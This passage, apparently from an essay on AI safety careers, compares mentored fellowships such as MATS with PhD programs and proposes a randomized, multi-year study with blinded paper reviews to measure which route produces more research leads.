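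The fellows also don't represent ordinary AI safety PhD students well, since most weren't safety researchers. Catherine Olsson, then at Open Philanthropy, doubted a claim that safety-minded PhD students were on average nearly as strong as competitively selected groups.

### A study that could compare them

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has no comparison group of PhD students. Kidd has suggested following the graduates of several short programs over time, which would help applicants choose among those programs but not between a program and a PhD.

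A better study would compare people who applied to both a PhD and a mentored program in the same year, were close to the cutoff for each, and got into only one. They would be much more alike than the average MATS fellow and the average PhD student. Organizers could make the two groups even more alike by drawing lots among applicants near the cutoff. MATS would lose little by doing this if it can only guess which of those applicants are better.

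Researchers would then follow everyone, including people who left the field, for at least five years after they applied. Counting from application rather than graduation would include the years when a MATS alumnus is already working while a student finishes a PhD. Many of the PhD group would still be students after five years, so a second check after eight years would be fairer to them.

At each check, several reviewers would read each person's best first-author paper without knowing who wrote it or where. They would score the choice of question separately from the execution, because a PhD is meant to teach students to choose questions. Anyone without a paper would get the lowest score instead of being dropped from the results. Reviewers would recognize some papers and should report when they do. The study would also record who came up with each project and how many people each participant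 supervises, which would identify research leads more directly.

Recruiting enough participants would be difficult. If 30% of one group and 45% of the other were leading research after five years, the study would need about 160 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MATS's summer 2026 waiting list had 63 people, most of whom probably hadn't applied for a PhD, so recruiting enough participants from such lists would take many cohorts. The Buterin fellowship never took more than eight PhD students a year, so the study would have to find most of its PhD applicants through university admissions.

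People who get only one offer may also switch routes later. Someone MATS turns down may join Astra, and someone who completes MATS may start a PhD the following year. The researchers should still compare people by their original offer, because grouping them by what they did later would make the groups less alike. But if many people switched, the measured difference between the routes would be smaller than the real one.

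A study of people applying in 2027 would have its first results in 2032, which is too late for anyone who expects AI to automate research before then. Old records could give a rougher answer much sooner. MATS first took open applications in summer 2022, when it accepted 33% of applicants, so the people it rejected then reach the five-year mark in 2027. If MATS kept the applications, someone could compare applicants who joined with similar ones who started a PhD instead. Open Philanthropy's rejected applicants from the same period would be less useful. Many were probably already doing a PhD, so comparing them with the fellows would mostly show what the fellowship money added.
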